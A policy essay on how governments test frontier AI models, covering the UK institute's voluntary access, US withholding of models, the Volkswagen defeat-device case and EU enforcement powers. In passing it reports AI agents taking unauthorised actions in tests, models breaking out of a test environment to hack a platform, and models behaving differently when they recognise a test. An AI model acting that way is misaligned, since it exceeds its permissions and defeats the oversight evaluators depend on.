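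The other document, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), is an agreement between the company and the institute's parent department. It runs for 36 months and covers AI in public services and scientific research as well as security, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind, UK govt sign agreement on AI opportunities and security* (2025). Digital Watch's *UK partners with DeepMind to boost AI innovation* notes that it is not legally binding. The plans include a version of Gemini that follows the school curriculum. The department whose institute tests Google DeepMind's models therefore also wants the company's help with public services. This gives ministers another reason to stay on good terms with the company, though it doesn't make the tests unreliable.

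*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that only legislation could give the institute the right to demand a model. Until the summer of 2026, the obvious risk was that a developer would lose interest, but then the developers' own government caused a more serious interruption to access.

### The White House steps in

In June 2026 the Trump administration blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department worried that users could get round the models' safeguards. The British government lobbied for an exemption, but City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that a source had told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. The block was temporary, and the administration lifted it for Fable 5 in July.

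Also in June, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that the White House had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. By mid-July, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026), the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

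Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, to American organisations only. The Financial Times then reported that the UK institute had not received it for testing. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. METR, an American non-profit, took part in testing the model. Anthropic did not explain the decision, but said it was working with the US government to widen access "as quickly as possible".

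That week, by contrast, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced model, before release (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). At that point, Anthropic's withholding of Mythos 5.1 could have been an isolated case.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed the models. Politico cited a senior official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models.

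Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic seemed to have complied so far, Stan adds. The senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That appears to conflict with the British tests of GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier, unless the Americans had already finished reviewing it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the September launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

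On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the White House (Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The real interruption was probably longer, because the White House must have made its request before Politico heard about it. The institute had also already missed the launch of Mythos 5.1, which came nearly six weeks before the reversal.

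The June block on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a binding export restriction, but as far as the reports show, the White House kept models from the British testers simply by asking developers not to share them. The reversal was equally informal, and it allowed developers to share their models with Britain but did not require it. Some cooperation clearly continued, since Anthropic and the institute published separate investigations of the August incident on the same day, 23 October.

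### For and against relying on consent

Voluntary access is quick to arrange. Neither government had to wait for a legislature to define a frontier model or list what a company must hand over. An agreement is also easier to rewrite than a law when the technology changes, and NIST says it drafted its agreements with that in mind.

Voluntary access can also give testers more than a law would. Companies have reason to limit access to models without safeguards, which are dangerous if they leak, and to unreleased models, which are commercial secrets. A company under legal compulsion might therefore supply only what the statute listed and have its lawyers answer the questions, whereas a willing one can explain an odd result or help to fix a broken test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment work. Even if none of those findings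 had regulatory use, they justify an arrangement that needed no legislation.

A common worry is that testers will go easy on a company that can shut them out. The UK institute's record is somewhat reassuring. In August it reported that agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions in its tests, which was embarrassing for two companies it depends on. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 four weeks later, but American policy explains this better than retaliation would, because Anthropic also kept the model from other foreign organisations and OpenAI submitted its next model as usual. However, outsiders can't see whether an institute softened or left out a criticism, or what the agreements let it publish.

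Dependence more obviously harms the choice of what gets tested. When access rests on consent, the developer picks the model, the version and the date. This can cause trouble even when the developer acts in good faith. A company that is behind schedule might hand over a model a few days before launch, and the testers would have to drop their slower experiments. A developer can also leave a model out without giving a reason, as Anthropic did in September.

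The Next Web quoted critics who drew different lessons from that decision. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that the UK institute has more capacity overall than the US centre. If Brundage is right about capacity, an American review is a poor substitute for the British tests, and skipping those tests is a loss for Americans too.

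Mandatory testing would help when a company is reluctant to give access, but much less when the White House is reluctant, as it was in September. If a British law required Anthropic to submit a model and an American export order forbade it, the company would have to break one of them or stop selling the model in Britain. The EU's experience is also a reason not to expect too much of mandatory testing. Its AI Office has legal powers over general-purpose models, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, a separate body, needed months of talks to get Mythos 5 and still didn't have Mythos 5.1 when it began testing.

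Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, expects more of this because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. McBride thinks any British AI strategy that relies on the institute for more than two years "is unserious". Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested that Britain would get American software earlier if it regulated online speech less. Byrne doesn't speak for the US government, but the remark shows how an unrelated dispute could affect whether a laboratory in London gets a model to test.

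The US centre's access is also formally voluntary, but the centre is in a stronger position because its government can put pressure on companies that refuse. Earlier in 2026 the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the first American company to receive that label, and the two are still in court over it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Companies that saw this happen will probably be more reluctant to turn away government testers. But the president and his departments control that pressure, and the centre does not. If the White House lost interest in testing, the centre would have only its agreements to rely on.

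The UK institute could still do some of its work without early access. It could test models through the public interface once they were released. It could also study open models, which are only months behind closed ones, and nobody could withdraw the copies it had downloaded. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on its relationships with the frontier companies. They also want it to support British testing firms, build up Inspect as a common tool, and research ways to verify what AI agents have done.

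All of that would be useful, but none of it would give ministers warning of a dangerous model before its release, and providing that warning was much of the reason for setting up the institute. Narayan told Sandle in August that Britain would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer did enough to protect the public, but didn't say how much access the institute would have to lose first.

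## What does a legal right to obtain and test products add?

AI developers can legally withhold a new model from the British or American institute, but carmakers cannot legally sell a new car in the United States without federal approval. To get approval, a carmaker must hand over test data and, if the government asks, the car itself. Car emissions are a useful example of compelled access because it failed for years before it worked. From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold Americans diesel cars that cheated on the official emissions test, although the regulator had the right to test any of them.

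### How a car gets its certificate

The Clean Air Act bars manufacturers from selling or importing a new vehicle without a "certificate of conformity" from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Manufacturers apply for a certificate each model year for every "test group", a set of vehicles with the same basic engine and emission controls. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own certificates for sales in that state, where emission limits are at least as strict as the federal ones.

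Most of the evidence comes from the manufacturer, which runs its cars through five standard test cycles. These imitate city driving, highway driving, hard acceleration, a hot day with the air conditioning on, and a cold day. The car drives on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that simulates a road, while instruments analyse the exhaust. Regulations fix how fast the car must go at each moment. The main city cycle lasts 1,874 seconds (about half an hour), according to *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), an audit by the EPA's Office of Inspector General. This precision makes results comparable between cars and laboratories. But the cycles are public, so manufacturers know exactly how their cars will be tested.

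The application must also describe the engine and its emission controls, and show that the controls will last for the vehicle's working life. The manufacturer must list and justify every "auxiliary emission control device", which is any feature, including software, that adjusts the emission controls in response to conditions it senses, such as temperature or speed. Some are legitimate, for example if they protect the engine from damage. A feature that weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason is a "defeat device", and the EPA won't certify a car that has one.

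The EPA then does confirmatory research, checking some of these claims at its National Vehicle and Fuel Emissions Laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. TransportPolicy.net's *US: Compliance and Enforcement* gives an undated estimate that the EPA checks about 15% of test groups. The agency picked two-thirds of these at random and most of the rest because they used new technology or a new design. When the EPA selects a vehicle because of the manufacturer's results, the testing takes place "as ordered by the Administrator", the agency's head, according to the copy of the federal rule on CustomsMobile. NIST's description of the US centre's agreements with AI developers includes no comparable power to order tests.

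The laboratory doesn't make the final decision. A separate compliance division chooses the vehicles and the tests, and interprets the results, while lawyers in another office handle serious violations. The laboratory also does research for new emission standards, according to EPA's *Vehicle and Engine Emissions Testing*.

Checks continue after the cars are sold. Manufacturers must test privately owned cars at about 10,000 and 50,000 miles and report the results, and widespread failures can lead to a recall. The Ann Arbor staff test used cars too, usually between one and seven years old, according to EPA's *Vehicle Certification and Compliance Testing*.

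This system can catch a manufacturer that reports the wrong numbers. After new rules in 2012, for example, the EPA audited manufacturers' figures for "road-load", the resistance a car has to overcome at a steady speed. If the figure is too low, the car seems cleaner and more economical than it is. The audits led to a $100 million civil penalty, and no outsider had to alert the agency first.

### Software that recognised the test

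Volkswagen engineers designing a diesel engine for the American market in 2006 concluded that they couldn't meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides and still make a car that enough people would buy. So they wrote software to recognise the published test cycles, as Volkswagen later admitted in its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice.

The software ran the emission controls properly when the car's movements matched a test, and cut them back sharply otherwise. Researchers who later examined the code found that it could hold up to ten test profiles, according to UC San Diego. Some of Volkswagen's engineers objected in autumn 2006, but a supervisor told them to carry on and, in effect, not to get caught.

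The company left the software out of its applications, and the EPA and California certified the cars. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test.

The EPA gave its inspector general three reasons for missing the fraud. Diesels were a very small share of American cars, so they hadn't received special attention. Volkswagen had hidden the software. And the confirmatory tests used only the standard cycles. The last reason is the most damaging, because even if the Ann Arbor lab had run those tests on every Volkswagen diesel instead of a sample, all of them would have passed.

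The EPA had some reason to be suspicious. Volkswagen had failed to disclose two devices on about 25,000 cars in the 1970s, and General Motors, Ford and Honda had similar cases in the 1990s. In 1998 the EPA responded by requiring manufacturers to disclose and justify every such device, but this relied on honest disclosure, even from a company that had decided to cheat. Roadside sensors in Colorado had also detected unusual emissions from Volkswagens, but the EPA used such data irregularly, and analysts noticed the pattern only in retrospect. The outside experts whom the auditors interviewed, however, saw no clear warning sign and had expected heavy American penalties to deter fraud.

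### Three cars on the road

The first strong evidence came from road tests of American diesel cars, for which the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, invited bids in November 2012. According to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the West Virginia University researchers who did the work, tests in Europe had found high emissions outside the laboratory, and the ICCT hoped to show European legislators that diesels built for stricter American limits could be clean.

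In the spring of 2013, the team drove three diesel cars fitted with portable instruments to measure their exhaust. Insurance Journal's *How Regulators Caught Volkswagen’s Diesel Deception* (2015), a Reuters account, identifies the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The five test routes covered highways, city streets and hills in California. The team also drove one car to Seattle and back, a trip of almost 4,000 km.

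*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on these routes, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW was generally at or below the limit but reached about ten times the limit on the hills. On its long trip, the Passat averaged six times the limit but was below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

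The two Volkswagens also passed the standard city cycle at CARB's laboratory in El Monte. The Jetta emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre and the Passat 0.016, against a limit of about 0.043. A broken exhaust system probably didn't cause the gap between the laboratory and road results, because it would have shown up in both. Cold engines couldn't explain the gap either, because the road tests began with warm engines, which usually run cleaner.

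Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars they had tested and didn't accuse Volkswagen of anything. Arvind Thiruvengadam told Autoblog (2015) that the team had wondered whether the company had negotiated an exception with the EPA. As outsiders, the researchers could rent the cars and measure the exhaust, but they had no right to see the confidential applications that would have answered that question.

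### From a strange result to an admission

The researchers presented their findings in March 2014 at a conference in San Diego that the EPA and California regulators helped sponsor. CARB, working with the EPA, then started asking Volkswagen for an explanation. The company's engineers blamed instrument calibration and test conditions, and a CARB official told Reuters that "every time it was something different."

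In December 2014 Volkswagen attributed the emissions to technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and agreed to recall the cars for new software. CARB's engineers then tested repaired cars and found that emissions had barely fallen. They also looked at diagnostic data stored in the cars' computers and noticed that the engines ran cleaner cold than warm, the reverse of normal. CARB gave Volkswagen these results on 8 July 2015, but the company kept giving the same explanation.

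Volkswagen had also been secretly improving the software. In 2014 its engineers added a feature that checked the steering wheel's angle, so that the software could recognise a dynamometer more reliably. They put it into cars already on the road through updates, and company representatives told regulators that the updates would fix durability and emissions problems. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes these events and more than 18 months of obstruction.

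The EPA then threatened to withhold certificates for the company's 2016 diesels. On 21 August, a Volkswagen representative privately told EPA and California officials about the deception at another conference. Volkswagen formally admitted it on 3 September, in a conference call that explained how the software worked. On 18 September, the EPA publicly accused the company of violating the Clean Air Act. About 482,000 cars were affected and could emit up to 40 times the limit, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

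The threat probably wasn't the only reason Volkswagen confessed, since CARB's evidence had also left it with few plausible excuses. But it gave Volkswagen a reason to stop delaying. Until then, the company could give a new explanation every few months and keep selling cars under its existing certificates. Without new certificates, it couldn't sell its 2016 diesels at all. The EPA could also withhold approval without proving fraud. Unexplained emissions were enough reason, so Volkswagen had to explain them.

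An ICCT researcher similarly told the Ann Arbor Observer that outsiders could ask why the cars were still dirty after their repair, but only the regulators could get an answer. The regulators needed both their scientists and their legal powers. CARB might have accepted the recall if it had been unable to test the repaired cars itself. Volkswagen could have kept arguing about the data if the EPA had been unable to refuse a certificate.

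In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. It had already committed more than $15 billion in separate settlements for the affected cars and the environmental damage.

### Tests that a manufacturer can't predict

On 25 September 2015, a week after the public accusation, the EPA told manufacturers that it would screen for defeat devices. It could now test any vehicle under conditions a driver might reasonably meet in normal use. CARB announced similar testing for diesels.

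The EPA calls these extra checks "special testing". Staff vary the standard cycles, make up new ones, or drive the car on the road with portable instruments like those the West Virginia team used. The agency already had the right to obtain the cars, so the main change was that manufacturers could no longer know the test in advance.

By 2 November the new screening had produced evidence of a defeat device in Volkswagen's larger 3.0-litre diesels, and CARB told the company that about 1,600 cars in California might be affected (CARB, 2015). The EPA accused Volkswagen over these engines the same day. Volkswagen had received the September warning along with every other manufacturer but hadn't volunteered the information. In January 2017 the EPA also accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal device in diesel Jeeps and Ram trucks. The settlement with Volkswagen required the company to test its own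 cars on the road with portable instruments.

Even a simple trick can get a product through a predictable test. The UC San Diego researchers found that the Fiat 500X ran its emission controls only for the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, roughly as long as many official tests. A longer drive would expose this.

Special testing takes resources, and the programme's staff numbers had stayed flat since 2012 while applications grew. In 2018 the EPA's inspector general found no written procedures for including special testing in the normal programme and worried that the agency might drop it when money was short. The inspector general wanted the EPA to give manufacturers general guidance without revealing the test methods, and also recommended regular reports from roadside sensors and state inspections to help decide which cars to test.

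Europe was moving towards road tests too. In October 2014 the ICCT pooled data from 97 trips by 15 diesel cars (ICCT 2014). Most of the European data came from members of a European Commission working group that was preparing to add road tests to the approval process. Carmakers' laboratory results were therefore already in doubt in Europe, although it was American regulators who got Volkswagen to confess.

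### The EU's powers over AI models

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act resemble some of the EPA's. Developers' obligations began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also deal with risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

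*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes several powers of the Commission's AI Office. Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand documents and other information from a developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if that information isn't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk at EU level. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

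If an evaluation raises serious concerns, Article 93 allows the Commission to require changes to the model, or to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Article 101 sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The fines also apply to developers that refuse access or give misleading information, so one that stalled the AI Office as Volkswagen stalled CARB could be fined for that alone.

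But the EU has no equivalent of the EPA's certificate. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but developers don't need its approval to launch. The EPA could withhold Volkswagen's 2016 certificates over an unexplained discrepancy, whereas the AI Office has to open an inquiry, gather evidence and justify an order while the model can stay on the market. A slow inquiry could end after customers have moved on to the developer's next model.

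Access to source code may also be less useful than it sounds. Reading Volkswagen's code could reveal the cheating because engineers had written the rules for recognising a test. A language model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, so reading the program that runs them would reveal little about what the model will do. "Other technical means" might include the weights, but the Act doesn't name them, and a developer would have strong reasons to resist handing them over.

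The EU has already amended the Act through the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028. It also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission still gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on schedule.

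The AI Office first used these powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information to several developers. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" but were harder to answer than that suggests. Such requests produce documents and explanations, like the paper half of an EPA application, but don't give the office's own testers a model to examine.

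Testing will depend on staff as well as legal powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers began. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff. The EU could therefore have a right to more access than its scientists can use.

A right to information is also of limited use if the regulator doesn't know what to ask about. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about this from a company blog post. The enforcement powers hadn't started yet, so the incident isn't a fair test of them. The Commission has since opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints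 from the public, and for companies that build on other developers' models. These could help the AI Office learn where to look, as the West Virginia study did for the EPA.

### Other AI laws

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, the science ministry can also demand documents from an AI company and inspect its premises if it suspects a violation. These powers could help the ministry find out whether a company has kept the records the law requires. But the Act has no equivalent of the EU's explicit right to evaluate a general-purpose model through an API.

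California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, and they can be penalized for false statements. The law doesn't entitle state scientists to run the models, so emergency officials would need a developer's permission to test one. California's car regulators, by contrast, could test a repaired Volkswagen when they doubted the company's account.

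## How can government scientists be kept independent of ministers and of industry?

A legal right to test products doesn't protect the people who do the testing. Ministers control their budgets and jobs, and sometimes choose their projects. Companies supply much of the information they work with and can offer them better-paid jobs. A defence against one kind of pressure can increase the other. For example, fees from drug companies pay for most of the FDA's drug reviews, which makes the reviewers less dependent on Congress but more dependent on the industry whose products they judge. The AI safety institutes are publicly funded, so a government can easily shrink or redirect them.

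### The end of the EPA's research office

From its founding in 1970, the EPA did most of its research in a separate Office of Research and Development, whose scientists tracked pollutants, studied how toxic they were and worked on ways to clean them up. Officials who wrote rules on air, water and chemicals could use the results, but the research office had a good deal of freedom to choose its own projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Proposed Reorganization of Its Office of Research and Development* (2025). The Ann Arbor car laboratory was never part of the research office, because the government put it in the air office, which regulates cars, when it set up the EPA.

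A reorganisation plan that leaked in March 2025 called for abolishing the EPA's research office and dismissing 50% to 75% of its staff. House Science Committee Democrats (2025) wrote to the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, saying this would be illegal. In May, Zeldin announced that the EPA would move scientists into the offices that write its rules. The same day, President Trump proposed cutting the research office's funding by $235 million, according to iNFOnews' *EPA announces broad reorganization that includes shuffle of scientific research*.

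The EPA announced the closure on 18 July, a week after the Supreme Court had cleared the way for large cuts to the federal workforce. Daly (2025), in *EPA eliminates research and development office as it begins thousands of layoffs*, reported that the office then had 1,540 positions at ten sites and that internal documents suggested up to 1,155 scientists could lose their jobs. In January 2026 some Republicans on the House science committee were still repeating the agency's line that it was not dismantling the office. The EPA formally told the committee of the closure 36 days later, according to Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at EPA Research and Development Hearing*.

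EPA (2025) gave two main reasons for the change. It expected to save $748.8 million, though that figure covers restructuring the whole agency, and it wanted scientists to work more closely with the people who make the rules. Industry groups and other supporters also argued that closing the office would reduce bureaucracy, according to Environmental Health News' *Trump administration moves to shut down EPA science office*.

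The second reason has some earlier support. The House Science Committee's *Advancing Environmental Protection Through Science and Technology* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, cites two decades of outside reports on problems at the office, including its isolation from the agency's scientific needs. At the hearing, Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chair, argued that scientists and rule-makers talk to each other earlier when they work in the same office. The FDA's biologics centre has combined the two jobs for years.

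Critics thought the agency was getting rid of inconvenient evidence. Justin Chen, who leads the EPA's largest union, called the office the agency's "heart and brain" and said that without it the EPA could not assess effects on health and the environment. The House Democrats pointed to the office's work on wildfire smoke and on PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, in drinking water.

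The size of the loss is disputed. *How Trump Administration Ended Independent Science* (Friedman, 2026) reported that the EPA had laid off, reassigned or pressured into retirement more than 1,500 experts, and that 124 researchers remained. The agency replied in *FACT CHECK* (EPA, 2026) that the reorganisation had led to no layoffs from the research office. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Friedman's total includes everyone who moved to another part of the agency. But more than 325 people had already left by the time the EPA confirmed the closure, and the agency's figures don't show how many of the transferred scientists still do research.

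Nextgov's *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (2026) cites a non-profit, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, which found 61 peer-reviewed studies by EPA scientists in roughly the first four months of 2026, compared with 339 in all of 2024. At that pace the 2026 total would be about 180, a little over half the 2024 figure. But papers often appear long after the experiments, so these counts are a poor guide to how much research the agency is doing now.

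### A science office with "no surprises"

The replacement, the Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions, opened in October 2025. *EPA science revamp calls for ‘much smaller’ office* (Reilly and Willson, 2025) reported that early plans described it as "much smaller" and focused on "statutorily required functions". The office has about 500 staff, a third of its predecessor's workforce at the end of the Biden administration. It was still operating in October 2026, when the agency celebrated the office's first anniversary (EcoPortal, *La OASES de la EPA repasa acciones clave proteger el medio ambiente*, 2026).

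The new office is part of the administrator's office, and its approval process is more political than the old one. In March 2026 Maureen Gwinn, a career scientist and then its acting head, sent staff a memo on how to get work approved. Projects had to fit the priorities of the agency and the administration. Those that met the scientific needs of federal or state agencies also needed support from "appropriate political leadership". *EPA sets ‘no surprises’ science policy, reassigns researchers* (Bogardus and Borst, 2026) reports that the aim was to ensure "no surprises".

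Gwinn confirmed this to Congress in June. She said she had written the memo after talking to senior leaders about keeping research in line with the administration's priorities. She also said some projects had been delayed while staff checked whether they touched on subjects covered by executive orders, but she had no examples to hand. When Babin asked whether the EPA's science had grown or shrunk, she said it was too early to tell.

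At a subcommittee hearing, Democrats called the EPA's new science office a "muzzle on scientists". The subcommittee's Republican chair, Scott Franklin, warned the agency against "stretching scientific capacity too thin" (Bogardus, 2026, *Democrats use hearing to slam new EPA science office*).

The EPA's main defence is that a political appointee also ran the old office, which is true. Jennifer Orme-Zavaleta, who retired in 2021 after 40 years at the agency, told Bogardus and Borst that the new rules for clearing publications were not very different from the old ones. But she thought the agency had replaced its multi-year research plan with case-by-case decisions, which would invite micromanagement. Chris Frey, who led the old office under President Biden, said political approval had become the main condition for starting a project.

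Elected governments are entitled to set priorities for public research, and scientists who answered to nobody would create other problems. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a definition of accountability that helps to distinguish it from control. People are accountable if others can see what they do and a competent body can make them justify it and impose consequences. Rost applies this definition to the oversight of AI systems, but it also suits government scientists. Under it, a minister can hold scientists to account by publicly rejecting their study and giving reasons, but not by quietly declining to approve it, which leaves nothing for anyone to examine.

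Political leaders can also reopen old findings. The former research office ran the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which estimated how much of a chemical people could be exposed to before it harmed them. Regulators inside and outside the EPA used its values. In April 2026 the agency's deputy head, David Fotouhi, told staff to review decisions based on them, citing stakeholders' concerns that the values exaggerated the risks, according to *EPA Directed a Shift Away from Using IRIS Values* (2026) from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. Some of the values may well be too cautious, but the agency had just broken up the office best placed to defend them.

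A week earlier, Zeldin had chosen Teresa Booeshaghi to run the new science office. She came from a policy job in the EPA's land and emergency office, according to EPA (2026).

### Why the law didn't save it

The House Democrats had argued that the research office was "enshrined in statute", but the laws on EPA research only require the agency to do research and to use it. An administrator can claim to be meeting those duties wherever in the agency the scientists sit. Around 1980 Congress told the agency to run a separate programme of long-term studies and to spend 15% of its research money on such work. Other laws require it to use the best available science when it regulates drinking water and toxic chemicals.

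Congress could have protected the office through the budget, but its two chambers disagreed. The Senate's appropriations committee proposed $491.4 million for research in 2026, close to the previous year's $501.4 million, and wanted the EPA to halt the closure immediately. The House committee accepted the administration's figure of $299 million and supported the plan to "right-size" the agency. Committee reports are not law. According to *EPA Eliminated Office of Research and Development* (2026), by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, the EPA started the reorganisation on 22 September 2025, about a week before the 2026 financial year began.

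The agency also has a Science Advisory Board, which Congress created in the late 1970s. Most of its 37 members come from universities. The administrator must send the board proposed regulations and the science behind them, and the board may comment. Its comments can expose a rule that misuses the evidence, but they don't help with a study that political leaders never approved.

Employment law gave individual scientists some protection, but managers could get round it by moving people. In April 2026 the EPA sent reassignment notices to the last 124 members of its research office and told about 35 of them to relocate. Friedman describes an East Coast toxicologist whom the agency asked to move to Dallas. One employee told Bogardus and Borst that those ordered to move included signatories of a letter criticising the administration's policies. The EPA doesn't comment on individual cases, so this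 is hard to check. But other scientists will have noticed that the agency put 139 signatories on leave the previous summer.

The nuclear regulator's research office had better protection, because by statute only Congress can abolish it. The office survived this year's reorganisation of the agency, but its staff still have to rank projects by their value to licensing, so the statute didn't protect its choice of research. The comparison is imperfect, because a commission runs the nuclear regulator and the administration wanted it to approve more reactors, which requires technical staff.

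### Laboratories without supplies

A government can also stop research without dismissing any scientists. In 2025 the FDA's toxicology centre in Arkansas lost about 75 employees to layoffs and resignations, roughly a quarter of its 285 government staff, who work alongside contractors and other researchers. Most of those who left worked in finance, personnel, communications and purchasing, according to Arkansas Business' *Federal Layoffs Hit Arkansas FDA Lab, Leaving Research In Limbo*.

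The loss of the purchasing staff was the most serious. The centre had a $77 million budget, but its researchers had nobody to order their materials. Bryan Barnhouse, who heads a state research group that works with the centre, expected experiments to stop as supplies ran out. A gap of a few months could waste years of work on a long animal study.

Something similar seems to have happened at the EPA. Environmental Health News' *EPA winds down health and environment research as lab operations halt* reports that managers at the agency's main health research centre told staff laboratory work would wind down because the agency had stopped buying supplies. The agency denied restricting purchases.

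Legal protection was slow to help in Arkansas too. The workers affected included recent hires whom the government had dismissed during their probation. They stayed on paid leave, unable to do their jobs, while courts considered whether the administration had exceeded its authority.

An AI safety institute depends on its suppliers in much the same way, because its testers need computing power and paid access to models. A large evaluation can use a lot of both. A department that wanted less testing could refuse to renew a cloud contract and still truthfully say that it had kept every researcher.

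### The US centre moves closer to the president

The US centre is easier for politicians to control than the EPA's research office was. The Commerce Department created it by announcement, and later changes to its name and purpose didn't need a vote in Congress either. In 2024 a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act and a House committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Each bill would have given the centre a basis in law, but neither passed before that Congress ended.

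The centre is also small. It has about $10 million a year and could lose much of its expertise if a handful of people left. Its leadership has also been unstable. ABC News reports that the administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has been acting director since then.

Around the time of that dismissal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, Reuters reported, citing The Information. They were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The three senior staff whom the administration planned to move to the White House in October would report to them. By November, the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office,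 two former officials told the Associated Press.

Some people see advantages in the centre being close to the president. The White House can get developers to respond, and the centre might gain influence and a larger budget, which it could use. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support. If the centre's staff find something alarming in an unreleased model, being able to quickly reach someone who can act on it could matter a great deal.

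Critics worry that the White House could change or play down the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Cairncross's position makes this a real concern, because his office has already mixed testing with foreign policy. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers. The evaluations of Chinese models could come under similar pressure.

The informality is probably worse than the closeness, because an official reporting line would at least show who had authority over the centre and whom Congress should question. If someone at the White House asked staff to soften a conclusion, there might be no written record of the request. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can't compare its conclusions with what the government says about them.

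### The British institute inside its ministry

The UK institute has seen less upheaval, but it has little more legal protection. It is part of the technology department, and no Act of Parliament created it. One technology secretary ruled out work on bias just by announcing it, and a successor could rule out any other subject in the same way.

Its staff are civil servants, which gives them some personal protection. Under a 2010 law, they must follow a code that requires objectivity and political impartiality. A minister who told them to falsify a result would be asking them to break that code. But the code doesn't stop a minister from cancelling a programme.

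British governments have given other scientific bodies more distance from ministers. Parliament created the Food Standards Agency in 1999 as a government department without a minister at its head, after the BSE crisis had damaged trust in a ministry responsible for both farmers' interests and food safety. The technology department has a similar mix of duties, since it both runs the institute and promotes the AI industry.

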